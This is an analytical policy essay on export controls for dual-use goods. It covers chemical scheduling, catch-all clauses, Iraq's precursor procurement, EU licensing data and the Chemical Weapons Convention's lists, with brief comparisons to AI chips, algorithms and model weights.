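# Governing dangerous capabilities assembled from widely available general-purpose inputs

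## General-purpose inputs and the three kinds of control

A general-purpose input is a good, method or body of data made for ordinary use that can also help someone build something dangerous. Industrial chemicals are the longest-studied case. Since the mid-1980s, groups of supplier governments have tried to keep certain chemicals out of weapons programmes without closing the ordinary trade in them. They have relied mainly on lists of named chemicals, catch-all clauses about end use, and declarations by industry. Computer chips, published algorithms and open datasets now raise a similar problem, and governments and researchers have proposed similar controls for them. Whether controls that work for chemicals also work for these newer inputs depends largely on features of the inputs that no law can change.

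Enriched uranium is rare, costly to produce and has few civilian uses, so almost any unexplained buyer is suspicious. By contrast, a solvent, a graphics chip or a public database has millions of lawful users. Refusing to supply it hurts all of them, and diversion (the passing of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user or use) looks to the seller like an ordinary order.

In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's advisory body on science and technology, distinguished between kinds of weapon in the same way. It thought export controls were most likely to work against nuclear weapons, because fissile material is hard and expensive to make. Pakistan, for example, had to abandon its efforts to produce plutonium when outside help ended. If a state was determined to make chemical weapons, the office expected controls to hinder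 the programme but not stop it. It expected controls to do even less against biological weapons, since food and drug companies everywhere use the same basic equipment. A few months earlier, the office had written in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* that steps relying on widely available know-how and equipment "make poor candidates for control efforts", and those are the steps that use general-purpose inputs.

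### Scheduling, catch-all clauses and declarations

Scheduling puts named items on a legal list that subjects them to licences, limits or reporting. The best-known lists are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and is administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its criteria, set out in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, weigh how close a chemical is to a weapon against its use in lawful commerce. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use, Schedule 2 covers riskier chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that it may make in such quantities. A customs officer can apply a schedule by identifying the item, without judging what the buyer intends. Because an unlisted chemical would pass unquestioned even if the buyer meant harm, the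 treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose (the general purpose criterion) and uses the lists to guide verification.

A catch-all clause covers that gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or is told of one by the government. *EAR Part 744*, a training presentation by the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes both triggers. The first, "knowledge", puts the burden on the exporter. The second is a notice from BIS. It can be public, as when BIS adds a company to its Entity List of restricted parties, or it can be an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for transactions that otherwise need none. For chemical and biological weapons, the US clause covers every item subject to the export regulations, however ordinary.

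The European Union's version also covers unlisted goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo, according to the EUR-Lex summary *Dual-use export controls*. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Austria, Italy and Sweden are among those that do (notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, 2026); Germany, France and the Netherlands do not.

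A catch-all clause works only if somebody knows the buyer's purpose, which is much harder to establish than the identity of a chemical. Exporters have long complained about having to establish it. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed ways to ease the burden on American industry, and one option was to abolish the knowledge test.

Under a declaration regime, firms or states must report what they make, hold or trade, and inspectors usually check the reports. The state learns which plants exist, how much they produce, and whether their inputs match their outputs. Officials learn very little from a single declared sale, but rather more from finding that a plant buys more material than its output accounts for. The duty can extend well beyond the listed items. Singapore Customs (2025), for instance, requires a licence to make some organic chemicals that appear on no schedule, which makes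 ordinary chemical plants visible to the authorities.

Declarations depend on someone being able to check them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared the OPCW, which can send inspectors into any member state, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff under the Convention, and it took defectors to expose it. The comparison favours inspection but is limited evidence on its own, because biological work is also easier to hide and Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the OPCW.

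States combine these controls. By 1994 the United States had 54 chemical precursors (chemicals used to make weapon agents) on its export list. A catch-all clause covered anything else that an exporter knew was destined for a chemical weapon in certain countries. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the new treaty's inspections to add "a kind of 'post-shipment end-user check'" on what happened to chemicals after they were exported under licence.

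### What a control can achieve

It is tempting to judge a control by whether the weapon got built. That is too blunt a measure, since a control can do any of five things:

- prevent the dangerous use altogether
- delay it
- raise its cost
- make the activity visible to people who can respond
- give prosecutors grounds for a case

Prevention is the rarest of the three kinds of control, at least where the input is general-purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment described one "frequently cited" success, the blocking of solid-fuel missile technology on its way from Argentina to Iraq, but that was specialised equipment with few other customers. Delay is more common, but it only postpones the weapon unless other measures are under way. The office itself justified export controls as a way to hold a programme back while diplomacy and other measures take effect.

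The most useful part of the office's analysis explains how controls make acquisition harder and more expensive even when buyers can get around them. A buyer still has to find a seller with few scruples. That seller may have only small quantities, and the buyer may get no spare parts or technical service for diverted machinery. Some buyers must use a more expensive way of making the product. These obstacles may stop a small group even if they barely hinder a rich state.

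Each time a buyer approaches another seller, it risks discovery, and one exposed purchase can alert exporting states to the whole programme. Routine paperwork can also expose a buyer. States in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, agreed to tell one another when they refuse a licence for a listed dual-use item, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot try another without that country knowing about the refusal.

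Prosecution, unlike the other four, usually comes after the harm or the attempt. Someone who ships ordinary solvent to a weapons plant may break no export law unless a control covers the shipment. A control makes the unlicensed shipment itself an offence, and commonly a false statement about the buyer as well, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone finished a weapon.

The effectiveness of these controls is hard to measure because a diverted shipment leads to a scandal and a court case, while a programme abandoned for lack of materials may leave no trace. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the costs fall mainly on the companies that make the controlled goods, and that reliable figures for lost business were also hard to find.

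### Five transfer tests

Some inputs give a control more to hold on to than others do. Five questions, the transfer tests, bring out the difference when a control moves from chemicals to something else:

1. Can officials count the input?
2. Do few firms make or sell it?
3. Does its type or quantity separate dangerous from ordinary use?
4. Is it hard to replace?
5. Can anyone see or stop its use after sale?

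Counting matters most for declarations, because an inspector cannot check an inventory that has no units. The number of firms that produce an input determines how many suppliers a government has to watch, and sometimes a firm will refuse a sale on its own. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that the two main American producers of an ingredient in pesticides and plastics had refused to sell it to the Pentagon. Their refusal held up the chemical-weapons programme, because the Pentagon's stock had run out that January and production at its plant in Arkansas had stopped. The count has to include suppliers worldwide, though. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the United States was the only producer of very few technologies useful to weapons programmes, so a control that other suppliers ignore mostly shifts sales to them.

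The test of type and quantity is whether the dangerous purchase looks different from the ordinary one. Schedules work only if it differs in type, and reporting thresholds only if it differs in quantity. If it differs in neither, a government can rely only on what it can learn about the buyer. Replacement limits how long any control lasts, because builders who can switch to another input, or make the controlled one at home, can avoid the control. The question about use after sale covers the period after the goods leave the warehouse, when diversion usually happens.

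The transfer tests closely resemble criteria already used in the literature on AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argued that computing hardware suits regulation because large installations are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, the quantity is measurable, and a small number of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. The transfer tests keep most of these criteria and also cover whether dangerous purchases look different from innocent ones, a question chemical regulators face every day. They treat replacement separately because excluding a buyer achieves nothing if the buyer can go elsewhere.

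### The tests on one chemical

Thiodiglycol is a good test case for the three kinds of control. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor reprinted a trade-magazine advertisement that promoted it as "a versatile product", with uses in textile printing, photographic developing and ballpoint ink. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 2. While diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Pugwash movement of scientists asked fourteen experts to work out how its rules would apply to thiodiglycol, as a model for other chemicals. Their study included a trial inspection at an American thiodiglycol facility.

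Officials can track quantities of thiodiglycol because it can be weighed and has its own customs code, as the OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) records. The trade-data site OEC can therefore put world trade in thiodiglycol at $3.82 million in 2022, a third less than the year before. Two other precursors in the brochure share a single code, so trade figures combine them. Customs data also exclude whatever a country makes and uses at home, which officials would learn about only from a declaration.

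The trade figures are encouraging but indirect evidence about the number of sellers. Germany and China together accounted for about 70% of exports by value in 2022. But the figures are by country, and a country may contain one producer or many traders who buy and resell.

The type of chemical does not distinguish a legitimate buyer from a weapons programme, because an ink maker buys the same molecule. Quantity helps somewhat, because the market is small enough for a large order to stand out against the buyer's known business. Zambia was the third-largest importer in 2022, at $498,000, ahead of India. That may reflect one industrial order or a mistyped customs form, and it is no evidence of wrongdoing, but an official would have reason to ask about it. Unusual orders are much harder to identify for triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 precursor, because it is used in soaps, cosmetics, floor polish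 and cement.

Thiodiglycol is easier to replace for a state with a chemical industry than for a group with no plant or chemists. Such a state may be able to make what it cannot import, though doing so takes money and time, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected more countries to gain this ability as they industrialised.

Controls work only partly after sale. Inspectors can visit a plant that holds the chemical in bulk and compare its stocks with its records, and once the chemical has gone into ink or cloth, there is nothing left to divert. But inspectors can lose track of a drum that passes through several traders, and nobody can disable the chemical remotely.

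### Chips, algorithms, weights and datasets

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying circuits that do arithmetic. Graphics chips, originally designed to draw images for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which is what modern AI needs. To train a large AI system, a developer links thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the system's training compute, and some laws use it to set reporting thresholds.

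An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a computer can follow, such as a procedure for sorting names or learning from examples. Researchers publish algorithms in papers and as code, and anyone who reads them can use them without taking them away from anyone else.

A dataset is an organised collection of records, such as web pages, photographs, gene sequences, or measurements of how poisonous various molecules are. Scientists put many datasets online so that others can check and extend their work. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, and the original publisher usually doesn't know how many copies exist.

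Training combines chips, algorithms and data. The algorithm runs on the chips and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system handles the examples in the data well. Those numbers, called the model weights, are the working content of an AI model, and they fit in a file. A developer can keep the file private and let customers send requests over the internet, so that it can see each request and refuse it. Or the developer can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing how they use it.

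Chips seem to resemble thiodiglycol more than algorithms or data do, because they are objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that access to data, algorithms and trained models is much harder to restrict than access to hardware. Later work keeps this argument but raises doubts about how long it will hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the main physical form that AI development takes, but allows that the kinds of chip that matter could change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that more countries may build their own chip industries and that dangerous AI work may come to need less computing. In terms of the transfer tests, new chip industries would add sellers, and lower computing needs would make a dangerous purchase harder to tell from an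 ordinary one.

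## Iraq's chemical purchases and the catch-all clause

In its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq used chemical weapons that it had made largely from imported industrial goods. More than 200 foreign suppliers gave major help to its chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a history by the UN commission that inspected the country until 2003. About 95% of the precursors and the vast majority of the processing equipment came from abroad. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as weapons plants.

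Iraq's chemical weapons programme bought its supplies as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The UN's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that pesticide factories of that period needed much the same technology, equipment and raw materials as a weapons plant. Iraqi farms also needed pesticides, so a salesman had little reason to doubt the order. UNMOVIC found that some suppliers knew what they were helping to build and that others did not.

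Iraq's chemical weapons program operated on an industrial scale. In 1994 its declared total of traceable imported precursors was 17,657 tons, according to the chronology CBW Events. Iraq eventually declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents between 1981 and 1991, and that its forces had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions. These figures are approximate. Iraq had earlier put its production at 4,340.5 tons, and inspectors could not check either total because Iraq said it had destroyed many of the records.

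For the first few years, Iraq negotiated and signed contracts directly with chemical manufacturers. It opened accounts at its own banks and at correspondent banks abroad, and the suppliers usually arranged the shipping. No international controls covered dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses), so a supplier could sell them to Iraq without asking any government for permission.

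### The Australia Group and Iraq's way around it

In 1984 a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War, and several governments began to require export licences for some precursors. Because each country had its own list, a buyer refused in one could order the same chemical from another. In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, some of these governments started meeting to align their lists, and they became known as the Australia Group. The group is informal and has no treaty. Its members agree on what to control, and each decides its own licences. Later in the decade they added chemical and biological production equipment to their lists.

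Iraq acknowledged that these measures hindered its weapons programmes. Its chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and its biological programme failed to buy the fermenters it wanted for a dedicated plant. Evidence from the buyer is rare in this field and deserves some weight, although Iraq may have had reasons to stress its difficulties to inspectors who suspected it of hiding weapons.

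The controls did not stop production. Iraq had made only hundreds of tons of agent by the end of 1984, so most of the 3,850 tons came after the first licensing rules. According to UNMOVIC, the buyers adapted by turning to companies in countries that had no controls yet or did not fully apply them, buying more than they needed while they still could, and ordering through real civilian bodies. The State Organization for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry, for instance, handled contracts for the chemical programme as if they were oil business.

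Iraq used chains of brokers to buy from sellers in stricter countries. A broker with an office in a third country used it to obtain an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. A trading company then bought from the manufacturer on the broker's behalf, and freight handlers moved the cargo several times before an Iraqi shipping company collected it in a neighbouring state. Each link added bank accounts and fees, which raised the final price considerably. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors this way, including several hundred tons of one key chemical on a single false certificate.

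That is a small share, perhaps 6%, of the 17,657 tons of traceable imports. The two figures come from different documents and may not count the same things, but the comparison suggests that Iraq bought most of its precursors by simpler means, either before the controls or from places that had none. If so, the gaps in coverage helped Iraq more than the forged paperwork did.

UNMOVIC deliberately did not name supplier countries, companies or individuals in its published history, so the best-known names come from court cases. In 1989 the Maryland manufacturer Alcolac pleaded guilty to breaking American export law in its sales of thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient and mustard-gas precursor. Intermediaries had passed its product to both sides of the Iran-Iraq War. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of the same chemical. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him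 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years, which an appeal court raised to 17.

Governments were already watching thiodiglycol, so neither case exposed a gap in the list. Alcolac's offence concerned where the goods went. Van Anraat's judges found that he had known what the chemical was for, but they reached that verdict 17 years after the war ended. They were applying the law of war crimes, which requires proof of a link to the attacks. An export charge needs no such link and can lead to an arrest while the goods are still in port.

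Iraq also tried to get around the control lists by making precursors domestically from more ordinary materials. It began several such projects after 1988, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted them. UN inspectors later concluded that monitoring also had to cover part of Iraq's oil, chemical and mining industries, because their by-products could serve as raw material for some precursors. Putting all of those materials on a control list would have meant licensing much of the chemical trade.

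### From lists to purposes

The United States responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990. It lengthened the list of controlled precursors. More importantly, it introduced a catch-all clause for chemical, biological and missile programmes of concern, which applies when an exporter knows that its goods are meant for such a programme or has been officially notified. Those rules are now in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. A companion rule restricts how Americans may support such programmes abroad, even when no American goods are involved.

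The legal authority behind these controls has since changed. Cremean (*AI Export Controls*, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate emerging technologies through both explicit lists and catch-all controls, but notes that people generally think of export controls as only the list.

The European Community adopted its own catch-all clause in 1994, and the current version is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821. It covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that can carry them, or for certain military uses. Under both the American and European rules, whether a shipment is lawful can depend on what the exporter knew when it left.

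### One order under each trigger

Suppose a chemical distributor receives an order for 40 tons of an industrial chemical that is on no control list. The buyer is a trading company in a third country, which names a tannery as the final user. The distributor may ship the chemical without a licence unless one of the triggers applies.

**The exporter knows.** A week later, the buyer's freight agent mistakenly forwards packing instructions that list the final recipient as a military institute, which the distributor knows is making chemical weapons. In the United States, that knowledge alone creates the licence requirement, so the distributor must apply to BIS for a licence or drop the sale. In the EU, the exporter must notify the national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. An American firm has to judge for itself whether it "knows", without that official decision.

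Under American rules, a sales manager who deletes the agent's message unread could still be found to have knowledge. The rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it when a person consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. The EU regulation uses only the word "aware", which leaves more for national courts to decide.

**The authority informs the exporter.** Suppose instead that the stray message never arrives and the distributor has nothing suspicious on file, but an intelligence service has learned that the trading company buys for the institute. Officials can write to the distributor and require a licence for this sale, or for all sales to this buyer. In the EU, the member state's licensing authority sends the notice. In the United States, BIS sends an is-informed letter, or may give the notice by telephone if it confirms it in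 writing within two working days.

Such a letter takes effect at once, needs no change to any list, and removes any later argument about what the exporter knew. It also lets officials act on secret information without publishing it. BIS has since used the same tool for AI chips and, in 2026, for Anthropic's AI models. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. If the distributor's competitor gets no letter and has no knowledge of its own, it can lawfully fill the order. BIS can prevent this with a public notice, although the notice also warns the buyer.

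**The exporter has grounds for suspicion.** Suppose next that the order looks odd, but there is no letter or stray message. The buyer offers cash, wants the drums delivered to a port warehouse, and cannot say why a tannery would need 40 tons. The *Information Note* of May 2026 in the Official Journal of the European Union lists 16 of the 27 member states as having adopted the optional suspicion trigger, although Belgium has done so only in Flanders and Wallonia.

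A distributor in Sweden would therefore need a licence for the suspicious order. A distributor in Germany would need one only if the signs were so clear that it was aware of the purpose, or if the authority had written to it. The United States has no separate suspicion trigger, but its wide definition of knowledge covers some of the same cases. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags, that it expects exporters to resolve before shipping.

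None of the catch-all clause's triggers applies if the buyer supplies a plausible end-user certificate from a real tannery, pays by bank transfer, and is unknown to any intelligence service, so the distributor may ship the order. Iraq's brokers aimed to place orders of this kind.

### What the European figures show

EU states issued 18,549 individual export licences in 2024 and reported 487 denials, or about one denial for every 38 licences, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The denied exports were worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01% of the EU's total goods exports to the rest of the world. That percentage makes refusals look rarer than they are, because the total includes goods that nobody would consider controlling, such as cars and wine.

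It is harder to establish how much of this came from catch-all clauses. The staff document published with the report, SWD(2026) 162, has a separate category for authorisations of "non-listed items". The European Commission's country figures for this category add up to 161 authorisations in 15 states, worth about €263 million. That is one for every 115 individual licences. The EU's reporting guidelines, which the compliance service Respectus reproduces, define catch-all controls to include some articles other than Article 4, so some of the 161 may not be cases of the kind described above.

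In the same report, the Commission gives €3.2 billion as the value of individual licences for "other/non-listed items". Most of that sum seems to come from licences for goods on national lists, which some states keep in addition to the EU's, rather than from catch-all clauses. France and Spain alone reported €2.9 billion in licences for nationally listed goods.

The table sets the non-listed authorisations of selected states beside their individual licences and their position on suspicion.

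| Member state | Individual export licences, 2024 | Authorisations for non-listed items, 2024 | Value of non-listed items (€ million) | Suspicion trigger, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 526 | 48 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Latvia | 94 | 22 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Poland | 199 | 16 | 29.0 | No |
| France | 2,952 | 13 | 137.1 | No |
| Slovakia | 28 | 12 | 63.4 | No |
| Netherlands | 611 | 5 | 7.3 | No |
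| Austria | 529 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Germany | 5,924 | 0 | 0 | No |

The wording of national law explains only part of this pattern. The 16 states with a suspicion trigger issued 112 of the 161 authorisations, but most of those came from Czechia and Latvia, and six of the 16 reported none. States without the trigger accounted for about nine-tenths of the authorisations' value. Germany reported no authorisations, which is the most surprising result because it issued almost a third of the EU's individual licences. Its exporters may drop doubtful sales after notifying the authority, or its officials may record such cases under another heading, but the published data do not show which.

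All 161 are also approvals, cases in which somebody raised a concern about an unlisted item and officials then allowed the export. The refusals are among the 487 denials, which the Commission does not break down by country or legal basis. So the public figures do not show how many sales European governments stopped with a catch-all clause in 2024.

### Why denials do not measure deterrence

Even a full count of refusals would not show how many dangerous purchases the clauses prevented, because an authority can deny only what an exporter asks to export. If the distributor questions the buyer about the tannery and the buyer disappears, the clause has probably worked, but there is no application to deny. A broker who expects awkward questions from Swedish firms may never contact one. A smuggler who ships under a false description does not apply either, so that failure is also missing from the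 count.

The trend in denials is equally ambiguous. The European Commission (2025) reports 568 denials in 2021, and Comsure's *EU's first report on dual-use goods export patterns by EU Member States* (2025) lists 831 in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By 2024 the number had fallen to 487. Exporters may have learned which customers to turn away, those customers may have found other suppliers, or officials may have become more lenient.

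A denial doesn't keep the goods from a buyer who can get them elsewhere, as Iraq did. Tracking refused buyers over time would give better evidence, by showing whether they obtained the item, how much later and at what price. UN inspectors could piece together something like this for Iraq because its defeat in war gave them access to its banks, contracts and staff, which governments seldom get.

### Objections to the catch-all clause

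Critics often point out that catch-all clauses depend on intelligence. Officials can inform an exporter only of what they know, and Iraq's purchasing bodies were good at passing as ordinary buyers. An exporter who checked on the State Organization for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry would have found a real oil organisation. UN inspectors eventually uncovered the network, but this took document searches, bank inspections and interviews with people as junior as truck drivers. Even then, some supplier governments would not disclose what they knew.

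This objection is sound, but a false certificate can also defeat a licence requirement for a listed chemical, as Iraq's several hundred tons of one precursor showed. The same inspections give some grounds for optimism, because purchases leave records with banks, shippers and customs offices in several countries, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq could not conceal them all. A catch-all clause gives officials legal authority to act when they find such a record. Officials in the EU can also see each other's denials of essentially identical transactions and consult the state that refused.

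Wilful ignorance is a harder problem, because a firm can benefit from not asking questions if its duty depends on what it knows. A distributor that questions the buyer and learns something troubling has to notify the authorities, while one that doesn't ask can ship the order. American law reduces this advantage by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove the avoidance. A suspicion trigger goes further, since it is easier to show that an order looked odd than to show what a manager believed. Its absence in Germany, France and the Netherlands is therefore a weakness, even if the 2024 figures do not show that it changes the number of licences.

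The evidence is weakest on uneven enforcement. In 2024 the EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering these controls, or about 15 per member state. They and other agencies carried out 1,353 compliance audits, member states reported 270 infringements, and the authorities imposed 144 penalties. Reported infringements rose from 192 the year before, but either more violations or better detection could explain the increase.

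Differences in coverage may matter more than staff numbers. Fifteen member states told the Commission that they had extended their controls on brokers to unlisted items, and 12, including Germany and France, had not. Brokers were central to Iraq's purchases in countries with controls. A buyer today can also go outside the EU, and Iraq's example suggests that a determined state will do this first. The Commission has responded by training officials from partner countries, and in October 2024 it held a meeting for them in Brussels on catch-all controls. It is also evaluating the regulation and says the review should identify shortcomings in the current system (European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026)).

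Exporters complain instead about legal uncertainty. A firm may not learn that it misjudged a buyer until it is prosecuted. A company that sells from several EU countries must also follow national variations that take up 60 pages of the Official Journal. An is-informed letter settles the matter for the firm that receives it, but these letters are usually private, so other firms cannot use them to learn which sales need a licence. Cremean expects American courts to uphold government agencies' export decisions, so a challenge to a letter would probably fail.

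The EU's notification rule is a sensible answer to part of this complaint. The exporter must report the facts, but the state is responsible for the decision. The rule delays sales to honest customers, which matters more to a small distributor than to a large one.

The reply to these objections is that lists cannot keep up with buyers, who can switch chemicals by placing a new order. The EU list names more than 1,800 items, and the Commission revises it about once a year to match what groups such as the Australia Group have agreed. Decisions that those groups took in 2023 became EU law on 8 November 2024. They added chemical precursors that European exporters could have sold without a licence in the meantime, unless a national list or a catch-all clause applied. Sometimes the groups do not reach agreement in time, and in January 2024 the Commission proposed adding items that they had failed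 to control because their own decisions were delayed.

This reply is a convincing argument for having a catch-all clause but a much weaker one for relying on it, because it shows only that the clause covers the substitute. Somebody still has to recognise the buyer. Governments that already know which destination worries them can avoid that problem with a narrower rule. The Netherlands, van Anraat's home country, still requires a licence to broker any of 37 chemicals to Iraq, whoever the customer is and whatever the broker knows or suspects. That rule covers only those chemicals and only Iraq.

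## The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals

A catch-all clause can make an ordinary sale unlawful because of what the buyer intends to do with the goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly defines a chemical weapon by the purpose a chemical is intended for, and its schedules, or lists of chemicals, only guide verification.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the treaty, in the text published by the OPCW, defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". These two conditions make up the general purpose criterion.

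The definitions behind it are very wide. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage of making one. Many ordinary industrial chemicals fit these descriptions, so in practice nearly everything depends on the exception. The permitted purposes are:

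- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but the same cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier plans to gas a village with it. Intentions are hard to prove, so the condition on types and quantities matters. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, and a store of several tonnes would be inconsistent with that purpose.

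The criterion still leaves room for argument about which purposes the treaty permits. In 2021 the treaty's members had to decide whether police may use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as opioids. They concluded that such use is incompatible with the treaty.

### Three schedules and their limits

The lists, called schedules, are in the treaty's Annex on Chemicals. Under the annex's terms, reproduced in FAS's *Guidelines for Schedules of Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Each schedule has its own limits on quantity and trade.

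The table combines the listing criteria with the main limits. The limits come from the treaty's verification annex, in copies published by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, FAS and the legal database Acts Online. The examples come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for listing | Past development or use as a weapon, or high risk because of toxicity, a structure close to a listed agent's, or a role in the last production step | Significant risk because of toxicity or importance in making a listed chemical | Past use as a weapon, or risk because of toxicity or importance in making a listed chemical |
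| Lawful trade | Little or none | Not in large commercial quantities | May be in large commercial quantities |
| Cap on quantity | 1 tonne per state, for all Schedule 1 chemicals together | None | None |
| Declaration threshold for a site | 100 g a year for a research or medical laboratory | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
| Transfers | Only between member states, with 30 days' notice and no re-export to a third state | Only between member states | To non-members only with an end-use certificate |
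| Example | Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene |
| Lawful use of the example | Calibrating tests for contaminated shellfish | Inks, dyes and resins | Making plastics |

The rules loosen most between Schedule 1 and Schedule 2. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and most production must take place at a single small plant with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. By contrast, a company may make as much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical as it can sell for lawful uses, provided that its government reports the larger amounts.

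Even the Convention's strictest rules, those for Schedule 1 chemicals, have had to accommodate ordinary users. The sending and receiving governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. For medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, they can notify it as late as the time of transfer.

The transfer rules now restrict very little trade because they distinguish members from non-members, and by 2023 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty. The ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members took effect in 2000, three years after the treaty did. It probably gave states with a chemical industry a reason to join, but it does not stop a member from buying Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for a secret programme.

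### Families of chemicals and the customs desk

A schedule entry can cover a single chemical or a family of chemicals that share a core structure but differ in the groups of atoms attached to it. Every combination of the groups named in the entry counts as listed unless the entry exempts it, so a family entry can cover chemicals that nobody has made yet. Listing by family works because chemists can describe a structure without naming each molecule that shares it, and because close relatives of a poison are often poisonous too.

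These entries are awkward for customs officers, who seldom see a chemical's structure. An officer usually has a name on a shipping document and perhaps a registry number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance. In an article for the Stimson Center think tank, chemist Costanzi and biodefence scholar Koblentz explain why neither is reliable. One chemical can have many names, but the lists give only one per entry. Variants of the same chemical can have different registry numbers, and a family of chemicals has no single number.

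The 2019 edition of the World Customs Organization's guide for officers gave registry numbers for more than 250 chemicals but left out the treaty's families of chemicals. An officer who relied on it could therefore let through a Schedule 1 chemical that the treaty covers only as a member of a family. The Australia Group avoids this problem by naming each precursor separately. When Costanzi and Koblentz wrote, its list had 65 precursors, 25 of which were on no treaty schedule. That list is easier to check, but it doesn't cover a chemical that differs slightly from a listed one.

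Costanzi and Koblentz proposed software that would convert any name or number into a chemical structure and compare it with the lists. American University now offers a free web application, described by Costanzi Research, that screens names and other text identifiers against chemical weapons control lists. Such a tool helps an officer interpret an accurate but obscure label, but the officer can expose a false label only by testing the contents.

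Families can also be too broad. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) describes inspections of textile plants that use flame retardants from the largest family in the schedules, although these retardants appear to have no role in making nerve agents. In 2023 the United States proposed simpler verification for that family, to free inspectors for more useful work. Costanzi would narrow some families and replace some single-chemical entries with new ones. Both changes are sensible, but each would require states to agree on which chemicals are dangerous enough to list, which they rarely do quickly.

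### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine was the first chemical weapon of modern times. German forces released it at Ypres in April 1915 (Arms Control Association, 2021). The convention's schedules do not list it, and water companies around the world use it as a disinfectant.

Syria joined the treaty in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed at least 1,200 people. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, and an international operation finished destroying them in January 2016. Chemical attacks continued, however, and most of those after 2013 used chlorine. Joining the treaty had not restricted Syria's access to chlorine, because the chemical has many lawful uses.

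The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 1,444 deaths in 38 chemical attacks before Syria joined the convention and 517 deaths in 311 attacks afterwards. It attributes nearly all of the attacks to the Syrian government. Costanzi considers the fall in deaths evidence of the treaty's success. Average deaths per attack fell from 38 to fewer than two, but the Ghouta attack accounts for most of that drop. Without it, the earlier attacks killed an average of at most about seven people.

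After Syria gave up its declared stockpile, there was no further chemical attack there on the scale of Ghouta, and destroying that much agent probably helped prevent one. But Syria appears to have kept some undeclared stocks, so other pressures on its government may also have mattered.

Listing chlorine in Schedule 3 would have done little in Syria. Chlorine seems to meet the criteria, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in bulk. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have similar histories, and both are on the schedule. Under a listing, large producers would have had to declare their output, and exporters would have needed end-use certificates for sales to non-members. Syria was a member, so it could have gone on buying chlorine for its waterworks.

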